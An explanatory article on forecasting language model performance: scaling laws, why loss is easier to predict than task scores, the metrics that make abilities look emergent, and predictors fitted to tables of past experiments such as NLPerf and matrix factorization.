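# Predicting the task performance of language models across datasets and training setups

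## What is being predicted, and how is a prediction scored?

Performance prediction means estimating a language model's score on a task without running the full training or the full test. A language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train one by adjusting its parameters, often billions of internal numbers, over a very large body of text. They then test it on downstream tasks such as answering exam questions, translating or writing code. Both stages are expensive. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they have to make the right choices beforehand. There are also more combinations of models, tasks and ways of prompting than anyone can test.

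Developers, users and evaluators want forecasts for different decisions. A developer uses them to choose a training setup, which is everything settled before training starts, including model size and architecture, data, amount of compute, and learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model). For example, *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice between 25 candidate bodies of training text, which it calls data recipes. A user needs to know which model to try, and at what size. Evaluators want to know which tests they can skip because the results can be predicted from other tests. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023) considers the needs of both users and evaluators.

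### The unknown function

Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, put the problem in a general form:

score = g(model, training procedure, languages, training data, test data)

Nobody can write a formula for g, so the only way to learn its value for one set of inputs is to train that model and test it. Xia and colleagues therefore used a second function, f, to estimate the score from numerical features of the inputs, including the number of training sentences, the vocabulary size and the distance between two languages. They fitted f to experiments with known scores and then applied it to experiments that had not been used to fit it.

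The features limit what f can take into account. Xia and colleagues described the model and its training procedure with a single label, so their predictor could not account for a change in learning rate or random seed (the number that sets a run's random starting point). Every predictor has such gaps, which depend on what its builders recorded or could find out.

For language models the known experiments usually come as a table of records. Ye and colleagues took theirs from BIG-bench, a large collaborative collection of tests, and gave four rows as an illustration:

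| Model family | Parameters | Task | Examples in prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 billion | strategy questions | 0 | 0.48 |
| BIG-G | 8 billion | elementary math | 3 | 0.19 |
| PaLM | 64 billion | describing a line of code | 2 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3 | 6 billion | elementary math | 1 | ? |

A model family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in nearly the same way. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's BIG-G and PaLM are model families that date from 2020 to 2022. The examples in the prompt are solved cases that the tester puts before the question. Ye and colleagues scaled all scores from 0 to 1.

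The predictor has to fill in the blank cell. The full table of 56,143 records contains many related results it can use, including those for other sizes of GPT-3 on the same math task, other model families on that task, and perhaps the same model given no examples or two examples.

### Loss, task scores and compute

Language models process text in tokens, short strings that are often a word or a fragment of one. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over all tokens in the text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

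Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity can each be calculated from the other, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed them as a common measure for comparing developers. The comparison works only if everyone measures on the same text, because some text is easier to predict. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on one fixed sample of the company's code.

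Pretraining loss is a model's loss on general text, like the text used in its main training run. Task loss is its loss on the correct answers to a downstream task.

Most published task scores are cruder. Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. In the multiple-choice tests that Magnusson and colleagues used, a model gets a question right when it gives the correct option a higher probability than every other option. Exact match is the share of outputs identical to the reference answer, so if the reference answer is "12", an output of "twelve" is marked wrong.

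Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, known as FLOPs. The usual estimate is 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D training tokens. Each token costs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) on the way forward through the network. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives

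6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues also counted the operations in detail for six smaller models, and the shortcut came within about 10% each time.

### The standard scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss, or a score, as a function of model size, data or compute. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one to their final losses:

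L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor. The loss cannot fall below E because people's writing is partly unpredictable, however good the model. A/N^α is the loss added by finite size, since even a perfectly trained network with N parameters does worse than the ideal predictor. B/D^β is the loss added by finite training, since training used only D tokens and a limited number of steps. All five constants come from fitting the formula to finished runs, and the exponents α and β set how quickly the two added losses shrink as N and D grow.

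The original constants were off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. They traced the discrepancy to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to heavy rounding of the printed values. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For Chinchilla's size and data the corrected law gives

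L ≈ 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974.

If Chinchilla and its training data were both ten times larger, using a hundred times the compute, the corrected fit would predict a loss of 1.886. The two penalties would fall by more than half, but E would stay the same. For Chinchilla itself, the original constants, even unrounded, predict a loss of 1.92. This differs from the corrected fit's prediction by 0.05, which is about a third of the distance between Chinchilla's loss and the floor, E, in the corrected fit.

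The formula has lasted. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, still call it arguably the most popular form for fitting scaling laws.

### What kind of prediction

Dataset-level prediction estimates a model's average score on a whole test set, while example-level prediction estimates whether the model succeeds on one particular test item. If a model will get 70 of 100 questions right, a forecast of 70% is perfect for the dataset but doesn't identify the 30 questions the model will fail. Two models can also both score 50% while succeeding on entirely different questions. Scaling laws and record tables like the one above use average scores.

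Interpolation means predicting inside the range of sizes, tasks and settings already observed, and extrapolation means predicting outside it. Filling the blank cell above is interpolation because the model family, task and number of examples all occur elsewhere in the records, though not in that combination. Predicting the performance of a model larger than any in the table is extrapolation, and Ye and colleagues' predictor did far worse there. A dataset can also fall outside the observed range, as when Xia and colleagues got poor estimates for a translation dataset whose sentences were much shorter than those in their records.

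A good fit to past data is weak evidence that a curve will extrapolate well. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted the standard scaling law to the reconstructed Hoffmann data. When they included all the runs, the curve matched them well, even at the largest compute budgets. When they fitted only the low-compute runs and predicted runs with up to 50 times more compute, the predictions were less accurate, and accuracy fell further as the gap in compute widened.

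Extrapolation is difficult partly because many different curves fit the same points. Mlodozeniec and Frei took four sets of real training runs and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of that spread came from poor optimization, which better software can fix. But on synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible one still gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

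The trend may also change. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that loss on OpenAI's code sample fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later models.

Predicting a value also differs from predicting a ranking. A forecast that puts every candidate exactly ten points too high gets every value wrong but ranks the candidates perfectly. Errors of one point can put candidates that differ by half a point in the wrong order. A developer choosing between two data recipes needs the ranking, while someone asking whether a model will be good enough for a job needs the value. The best prediction method can also differ. Ye and colleagues recommended a small neural network for exact values and methods built on decision trees for rankings.

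### Measuring the error

To score a predictor, researchers hide some of the results they already have. Xia and colleagues split their records at random into five parts, fitted the predictor on four and compared its estimates with the true scores in the fifth. They repeated this until they had tested the predictor on every part. A random split mostly tests interpolation, so a good result does not carry over to larger models.

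Suppose a predictor produces these estimates for four models on one task:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Predicted score | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. Here the misses are 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.20, which average 0.065. Root mean square error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root. Here it is 0.10, higher than the mean absolute error because squaring gives the one large miss most of the weight. Both measures are in the same units as the score.

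Relative error divides each miss by the actual score, so the same miss gives a larger relative error when the score is low. A miss of 0.02 is 10% for model A and about 3% for model C. Readers need to know which kind of error a paper reports, because "5% error" may mean five points on the test or one twentieth of the score.

RMSE and mean absolute error are hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is to predict the average score for every model. In the table that average is 0.50, and guessing it for all four models gives an RMSE of 0.22, so the predictor has cut the typical error by more than half. If the four models score 0.48, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52 on a second task, and a predictor misses each score by 0.05, its RMSE is 0.05. That is about half the RMSE in the first example, but it is worse than guessing the average, which would give 0.014.

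Stronger baselines use a little more of the table. Xia and colleagues also tried the average score of other models on the same dataset. Ye and colleagues included a baseline that adds a fixed correction for the model and another for the task to the overall average. A complicated predictor that cannot beat these baselines has learned little beyond which tasks are easy and which models are good. Xia and colleagues also warned against comparing RMSE across tasks with different scales. Their translation scores, measured in BLEU, typically ran from 1 to 40, while accuracy on one grammar task ran from about 2 to 88.

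R² builds the simple baseline into the measure:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances of the actual scores from their average)

R² gives the share of the variation in scores that the predictor explains. A perfect predictor gets 1, guessing the average of the test scores gets 0, and doing worse than that gets a negative value. The predictor in the table gets 0.79, and the one on the flat task gets −11.5.

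R² can be misleading when researchers compute it over many tasks at once, because much of the variation in scores comes from some tasks being harder than others. Suppose ten tasks have equally many records, and the standard deviation across all the scores is 0.3. If a predictor misses by 0.03 on every record in nine of the tasks and by 0.20 on every record in the tenth, its overall R² is still about 0.95. Computing R² separately for each task reveals the large errors on the tenth, but Ye and colleagues noted that the values are then hard to compare because each task has a different denominator. It is safest to report both RMSE and R² for each task, alongside a baseline.

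Magnusson and colleagues scored predicted rankings by decision accuracy, the share of all candidate pairs in which the predicted winner is the actual winner. Their 25 data recipes make 300 pairs, and random guessing would get about half of them right. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) applies the same measure to the same 25 recipes.

Decision accuracy weights all pairs equally, which can be misleading. In the four-model table, the predictions order five of the six pairs correctly, for a decision accuracy of 83%. But the one mistake, between models C and D, would lead a developer to pick C and give up 20 points.

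The actual winner can also be uncertain. Magnusson and colleagues trained their largest models, which had one billion parameters, three times per recipe with different random seeds. For some recipes, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was as high as two percentage points on most tasks, so they averaged the three runs before choosing the winner. When two recipes differ by less than that, a single run of each may not show which is better, and a prediction that disagrees with the result may still be right.

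## Why is loss easier to predict than task scores?

As language models grow, their loss on general text falls along a smooth curve. Scores on particular tasks change less regularly, and some stay near zero through several model sizes before rising sharply. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) called this combination paradoxical in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Task scores need their own forecasting methods because a developer can forecast how well the next model will predict text in general and still not know what it will be able to do.

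### Smooth loss, sudden abilities

For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition jumped as the models got larger. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher models made a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored below 30%, and the largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

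*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) called such abilities emergent because smaller models lack them, larger models have them, and they could not be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. But the models in these early examples were far apart in size. GPT-3 had no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so the results cannot show whether addition improved suddenly or steadily across that gap.

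Ganguli and colleagues compared loss to the average weather over a season, and task scores to the weather on a single day, which is harder to forecast. Loss is an average over every token in a huge body of text, and one task makes up a tiny part of that text. Suppose the digits in answers to three-digit sums account for one token in every 100,000. If a model goes from guessing among ten digits (a loss of ln 10, or 2.30) to near certainty (a loss of 0.10), its average loss falls by 2.20/100,000, or 0.000022, which is far too little to show up on a loss curve.

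The score on one task can jump even when loss changes smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that it was unclear why such jumps happen. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same test.

### Scores that need every token right

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, blamed the way researchers score answers. Under exact match, for example, a ten-token answer counts only if all ten tokens are right:

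| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

An improvement from 0.50 to 0.80 per token is large but adds little to the last column, whereas going from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49 points. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the token edits needed to turn each output into the correct answer, they found gradual improvement instead of a sudden jump.

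The table assumes that token errors are independent and equally likely on every question, but real errors cluster in particular questions. A model that answers nine in ten questions perfectly and gets every token of the tenth wrong has a per-token accuracy of 0.90. Its exact-match score is also 0.90, but the table gives 0.35 for that accuracy. A forecaster therefore needs to know how errors are distributed across questions as well as how common they are.

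Even when the calculation is right, converting per-token accuracy to an exact-match score magnifies small errors. For a ten-token answer, a one-point error in forecast accuracy can become a six-point error in the score. If the forecast accuracy is 0.95 but the true value is 0.94, the predicted score is 0.60 and the actual score is 0.54.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that a smoother measure does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is the score evaluators care about. The objection seems fair. A program with 95% of its tokens right may not run at all, so a smooth rise in the per-token score is little help to a user who needs working programs. Still, the scoring explanation suggests a practical approach of forecasting the smooth measure first and then converting the forecast into a score.

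### Multiple choice and the wrong options

Answers to multiple-choice questions can be a single letter, so the ten-token argument cannot explain a jump like Gopher's on MMLU. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a mark:

1. Start with the log probability that the model gives the correct option, out of everything it could write.
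2. Convert this into an ordinary probability.
3. Divide by the total probability of the listed options, to get the correct option's share.
4. Mark the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

The third step brings in the wrong options. The following invented example has four options:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.010 | 0.020 |
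| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.004 | 0.025 |
| Probability of the other two wrong options together | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Correct option's share of the four | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Mark | right | wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option twice the probability, so its loss on that answer is lower (3.91 against 4.61). It still gets the question wrong, because the probability of one wrong option grew faster. A forecast of loss on the correct answer predicts only that answer's probability. It doesn't predict how the other 98% will be spread over everything else the model might write, and the score depends on the small part that goes to the wrong options.

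To measure this effect, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) with models from 70 million to 13 billion parameters. They included many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. They used twelve benchmarks, which are standard tests, all multiple-choice, including MMLU and ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. For each question, they calculated the correlation between score and training compute across the models in a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a higher score.

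On ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct option. Converting to ordinary probability didn't change the correlations, since it keeps the models in the same order. When that probability was divided by the total probability of the listed options, only 40% of questions were still above 0.75, and scoring answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. Across all the combinations tested, the correlations weakened in this order at least 82% of the time.

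The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the share of probability a model gives each option and the ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the rest). It changes smoothly instead of jumping between right and wrong, but using it did not restore the lost correlation. So the wrong options themselves weaken the correlation, and a smoother metric cannot fix that.

Correlation with compute is an imperfect measure of predictability. If every model gets a question right, compute has no variation in scores to explain, but the score is very easy to predict. A test's average score can also be easier to predict than the score on a single question. If the probabilities of wrong options fluctuated independently from question to question, most of the fluctuation would cancel in an average over a thousand questions. For the average to move unexpectedly, wrong options on many questions have to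 become more or less probable together. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options change with compute regularly enough to suggest that scaling laws for wrong options may be possible.

### Success rates too small to see

A test can also miss progress because it is too coarse. If a small model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the test gives it one attempt at each of 100 problems, it will almost certainly score zero. A model that succeeds 50 times as often would probably score zero as well.

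Hu and colleagues dealt with this using PassUntil, a method that generates and checks answers until r of them have passed, with r set to 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. With r = 1, a model that first passes on attempt 5,000 gets an estimate of 0.0002. They capped the number of attempts, for example at 100,000, to avoid sampling forever on questions the model can't answer.

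The estimate is rough for any one question. With r = 1, it averages about 0.007 when the true success rate is 0.001, because a lucky early pass produces a very high estimate. Checking 100,000 answers to one question also takes a lot of work unless a program can do it.

The reward is a curve that can be extended. Hu and colleagues assumed that each token's loss on a correct answer falls toward zero as a power of model size, with the same exponent for every token. Multiplying the token probabilities then gives

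success rate = exp(−c/N^α)

for a model with N parameters. The constants c and α come from fitting the formula to small models. Taking logarithms twice turns it into a straight line:

ln(−ln(success rate)) = ln c − α ln N

For example, suppose a small model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and each tenfold increase in size halves −ln(success rate). The success rates at five successive sizes are 0.00001, 0.003, 0.06, 0.24 and 0.49. An ordinary test would probably show zeros for the first two sizes and then what looks like a sudden new ability. But if we plot ln(−ln(success rate)) against the logarithm of model size, all five points fall on a straight line.

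Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict the largest. On a code-writing test their forecast was off by 0.05%, which is excellent whether the figure means percentage points or a share of the score. However, the second-largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so the forecast was for a model only 1.6 times larger. The result shows that small models' tiny success rates help predict how larger models will perform, but it is weaker evidence of how much larger those models can be.

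They described two ways to fit the curve. The dataset-level fit averages the success rates over all questions and fits one line. The example-level fit gives each question its own c and α, then averages the resulting curves. The two can disagree when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a test has one easy question, which a small model passes 82% of the time, and one hard question, which it almost never passes. Suppose again that each tenfold increase in size halves −ln(success rate) on both. At the first two sizes the average scores are 0.41 and 0.45. A line through those averages predicts 0.57 for a model 1,000 times larger than the second. The true average would be 0.68, because success on the hard question would have risen to 37%. The example-level fit would predict 0.68, provided the small models were sampled enough times to measure their success rate on the hard question.

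PassUntil works only on tasks where random guessing scores zero, so it cannot show what happens on four-option exams, where guessing hides small gains. Some tasks also did not follow the line even under fine measurement. Their success rates rose smoothly but faster and faster, a pattern Hu and colleagues named accelerated emergence. They ruled out one explanation based on multi-step reasoning and hypothesized that models may develop several internal circuits for the same task.

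### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can also hide movement in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted test questions by difficulty and plotted each group separately. On hard questions, scores first fell as models grew and later rose. On easy questions they rose, dipped, and then improved steadily. These invented scores, in percent, have that shape:

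| Model size | Smallest | Second | Third | Fourth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 30 | 40 | 35 | 55 | 80 |
| Hard questions | 25 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 40 |
| Average | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 40 | 60 |

Someone who saw only the averages for the first three sizes would conclude that nothing was changing. The overall score rises sharply when scores on the easy questions stop dipping and begin a lasting improvement.

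This fits well with the evidence on wrong options. If the hard questions have four options each, a score of 15% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model tends to choose particular wrong answers. Grouping questions by difficulty also gives a reason for many of them to shift together, which the explanation based on wrong options lacked. It is still unclear why the scores of the two groups move as they do. Splitting a test by difficulty reveals the dip on easy questions, but it doesn't explain it or predict the model size at which it will end.

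### When larger models do worse

Inverse scaling, where scores fall as models grow, does not fit easily with any of these accounts. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) presents eleven such tasks, collected through a public contest. In one, the model must complete a famous phrase with an unusual ending. Larger models have memorized the phrase better, so they are more likely to give the familiar ending, which is wrong.

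Finer measurement doesn't help much here, because the model really is becoming less likely to answer correctly. Low loss on general text can even contribute to the decline. The familiar ending is nearly always the right prediction in ordinary text, so training teaches the model to favor it, but in this task the familiar ending is wrong.

The decline doesn't always last. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, tested larger models on the same eleven tasks. Scores kept falling on only four, and on six they fell and then recovered. A forecaster extrapolating the early decline would have got the direction wrong on those six. The models date from 2022 or earlier, but the problem is general, because points from one side of a turn may give no sign of where the turn will come.

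All the methods so far also need a test for the ability being predicted, so they can't extrapolate scores for an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that people may discover an ability only when somebody happens to give a model the right input, sometimes after its release.

### Loss is predictable for one recipe

A scaling law for loss also applies only to models built in the same way. Hu and colleagues got their orderly loss curves from models with consistent proportions, up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and training settings chosen by published rules. Ganguli and colleagues compared model size, data and training to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the gain from adding the others. If a developer finds better data or a better architecture, the law's fitted constants no longer apply.

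OpenAI's own record spans many such changes. Pachocki argued that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that progress in prediction should therefore be tracked. Cotra and Denain found that the loss in his figures fell about seven times faster after February 2026.

This bend does not refute the standard scaling law, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, not training compute. Either more compute or a better recipe could steepen a trend over time, and outsiders cannot separate the two effects without the same chart plotted against compute. Raschka (2026) wished for such a chart in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

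OpenAI's perplexity data may reflect a stall followed by a recovery. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) pointed to the small difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and the large drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw called this the explanation to beat but did not claim to know that it was true. If gw is right, the slow trend before 2026 was the unusual part, and the steep one may not last once OpenAI has caught up.

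The measurement could also explain part of the shape. Don't Worry About the Vase raised the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. If a passage has a total loss of 250 and the tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 1.00. If a tokenizer with longer tokens cuts the same passage into 200, an equally good model would have a loss per token of 1.25. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would have hidden some of the early progress. The sample of code was also small, though the blog doubted that the bend was an artifact.

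Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. They had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

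In 2026, task scores may even have been easier to predict than loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news summary, describes a research note from METR, where Cotra and Denain work. According to the summary, the improvement in loss sped up four to ten times, depending on the fit, but two indexes of model capability show no matching change in trend. If that is right, extending the old trends would have predicted the indexes better than loss. The METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long output, such as written reasoning before an answer. Progress there could have kept capability rising while loss was nearly flat.

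## Can records of past experiments predict a new result?

Forecasters can also predict a task score directly from the features and scores of finished experiments, without using loss. Their accuracy depends largely on how much the new experiment resembles the old ones.

### Describing an experiment with features

Xia and colleagues built the predictor NLPerf in 2020, when researchers usually trained a separate system for each task and language. They wanted to know, for instance, how well a translation system would work for a language pair nobody had tried.

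Xia and colleagues measured the distance between two languages in six ways, including geography, ancestry, syntax and sounds. They described the training data with these features:

- the number of training examples
- the size of the vocabulary
- the average sentence length
- the overlap between two vocabularies (the words they share, divided by the sum of their sizes)
- the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, and how much this ratio differs between two bodies of text

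For tasks about grammar they added others, such as how often the object follows the verb.

NLPerf makes its predictions with 100 gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree splits the records into groups by thresholds, such as more or fewer than 100,000 training sentences, and predicts one value for each group. In boosting, each new tree is trained to predict the error left by the earlier trees. NLPerf adds only a tenth of each tree's correction. If the current prediction is 10 points too low and the next tree predicts that error exactly, the prediction rises by one point.

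Xia and colleagues tested NLPerf on nine tasks. Four involve transfer, in which a system learns from data in one language and is applied to another. The table compares NLPerf's RMSE with that of the best simple average, such as the average score of all experiments with the same target language.

| Task | Records | Best simple average | NLPerf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Wikipedia text | 995 | 5.12 | 2.50 |
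| Translation, TED talks | 54 | 12.65 | 6.18 |
| Translation into English, with transfer | 2,862 | 2.24 | 1.43 |
| Parsing sentences, with transfer | 870 | 12.05 | 6.24 |
| Tagging parts of speech, with transfer | 1,531 | 8.92 | 7.37 |
| Linking names to a database, with transfer | 477 | 8.61 | 7.82 |
| Building bilingual dictionaries | 264 | 8.77 | 6.87 |
| Analyzing word forms | 642 | 5.22 | 3.18 |
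| Parsing sentences, 25 systems | 1,800 | 4.96 | 3.54 |

NLPerf had the lower error on all nine tasks, but the margin varied a lot. It halved the error on Wikipedia translation but cut it by only 9% on entity linking, because the target language alone accounts for most of what the features can predict there.

Ten translation researchers, each with at least three published papers on the subject, also tried to predict the TED scores. Their RMSE was 9.38 when they saw only the features and 7.29 when they could also see the scores of the other language pairs. NLPerf had an RMSE of 6.04, and guessing the average gave 12.64. Only one of the ten researchers did about as well as NLPerf. The comparison was small, since the task has 54 records and the researchers estimated a fifth of them.

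Another test varied the amount of training data for one language pair at a time. Xia and colleagues trained Turkish–English systems on 10,000 to 478,000 sentences and compared the actual scores with predictions from a model fitted to all the other pairs. The RMSE was 1.83 BLEU points, which is very low given that most scores lie between 1 and 40. For Portuguese–English, with 100,000 to 2.5 million sentences, it was 9.97. Portuguese systems scored well even with little data. Only two other experiments in the records scored as high as 34, so the model's trees, which predict from groups of similar records, had almost no similar records to use.

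An overall score can also hide a weakness. A system that finds names in text might score 90 overall but 75 on names longer than five words. *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021, not the team that studied BIG-bench) predicted separate scores for groups of examples like these. On finding names, boosted trees had an RMSE of 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.209 for guessing the average. No method was best in every case. On tagging parts of speech, a method that fills in a table of scores had an RMSE of 5.86, against 7.32 for the type of trees NLPerf used.

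The same team checked how far users could trust the predictions. They refitted each predictor on many random resamples of the records and used the spread of its predictions as a confidence interval. The intervals were too narrow for every predictor. On translation, the true score fell outside even the full range of resampled predictions 19% of the time with the type of boosted trees NLPerf uses, and 56% of the time with LightGBM, another version of boosted trees whose predictions were slightly more accurate. Resampling shows how much a prediction depends on which records are in the table, but it can't detect an error that all the refitted predictors share.

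### Filling in a grid

If every experiment pairs one model with one task, the records form a grid, and a predictor can fill the gaps without any features. Here is the smallest possible case:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.70 | ? |

Model B beats Model A by 0.10 on Task 1. If the gap is the same on Task 2, Model B will score 0.50. As a formula:

score = overall average + model effect + task effect

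The overall average is 0.55. The model effects are −0.05 for A and +0.05 for B, and the task effects are +0.10 and −0.10, so the missing score is 0.55 + 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.50.

This formula assumes that a better model is better by the same amount on every task. Matrix factorization drops this assumption by adding an interaction term. Each model and each task gets a short list of numbers, and the interaction is the sum of the products of matching numbers. Suppose each list has one number, which happens to reflect a model's coding skill or how much coding a task requires. If Model B has 0.5, Task 2 has 0.3, and Model A and Task 1 both have 0, the interaction adds 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 to the missing cell, and the prediction becomes 0.65.

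The three known scores are equally consistent with a missing score of 0.50 or 0.65, so this grid is too small to determine the interaction. A larger grid can determine it if Model B does unusually well on other tasks with a pattern of scores like Task 2's. The fitted numbers need not correspond to any skill a person would recognize.

In *Performance Prediction via Bayesian Matrix Factorisation for Multilingual Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Schram, Beck and Cohn (2023) applied this method to six of the NLPerf tasks. The rows and columns of their grids represented languages. For example, each cell in the parsing grid held the score of a parser trained on one language and tested on another. They also tried adding a weighted sum of NLPerf's features to the formula.

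In Schram and colleagues' test on parsing, NLPerf had an RMSE of 6.23, while factorization had 3.36 without features and 2.25 with them. On Wikipedia translation, where a third of the grid was empty, factorization did worse than NLPerf without features (2.73 against 2.49) and better with them (2.15). On bilingual dictionaries, its best RMSE was 9.07, worse than NLPerf's 8.78. The researchers suspected this was because the grid was only 15 by 15, with many cells empty, and the only features were distances between languages.

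The Bayesian version samples many sets of numbers that fit the records instead of choosing one best set. It reports a credible interval, a range that should contain the true score with a stated probability if the method's assumptions hold. It is somewhat less accurate on parsing, where the best RMSE was 2.92, but the intervals help a developer see which experiments to skip. For dictionaries between Russian and Korean, or Belarusian and Spanish, the upper end of the 95% interval lay between 15 and 20, so building them looked pointless. The intervals were generally wider where a row or column held few scores, but some true scores still fell outside them.

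A new language has no scores in its row or column, so the interaction cannot be learned and the prediction depends entirely on the features. Factorization with features predicted better than NLPerf when the parser was applied to the new language (RMSE 6.78 vs. 10.62), but worse when the parser was trained on it (11.16 vs. 8.08). Someone who expects new languages should test the predictor for the role those languages will have.

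### Why random splits flatter a predictor

Ye and colleagues extended these methods to general-purpose language models in their BIG-bench study. Its 56,143 records cover 313 subtasks and 51 models from six families, three of which are variants of BIG-G.

On a random split, a small neural network and boosted trees both reached an R² of 0.95, with a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the result depends on which records the researchers hide:

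| R² of each method | Random records hidden | All records for some family–task pairs hidden | A block of families × tasks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model effect + task effect | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus interaction | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Boosted trees | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

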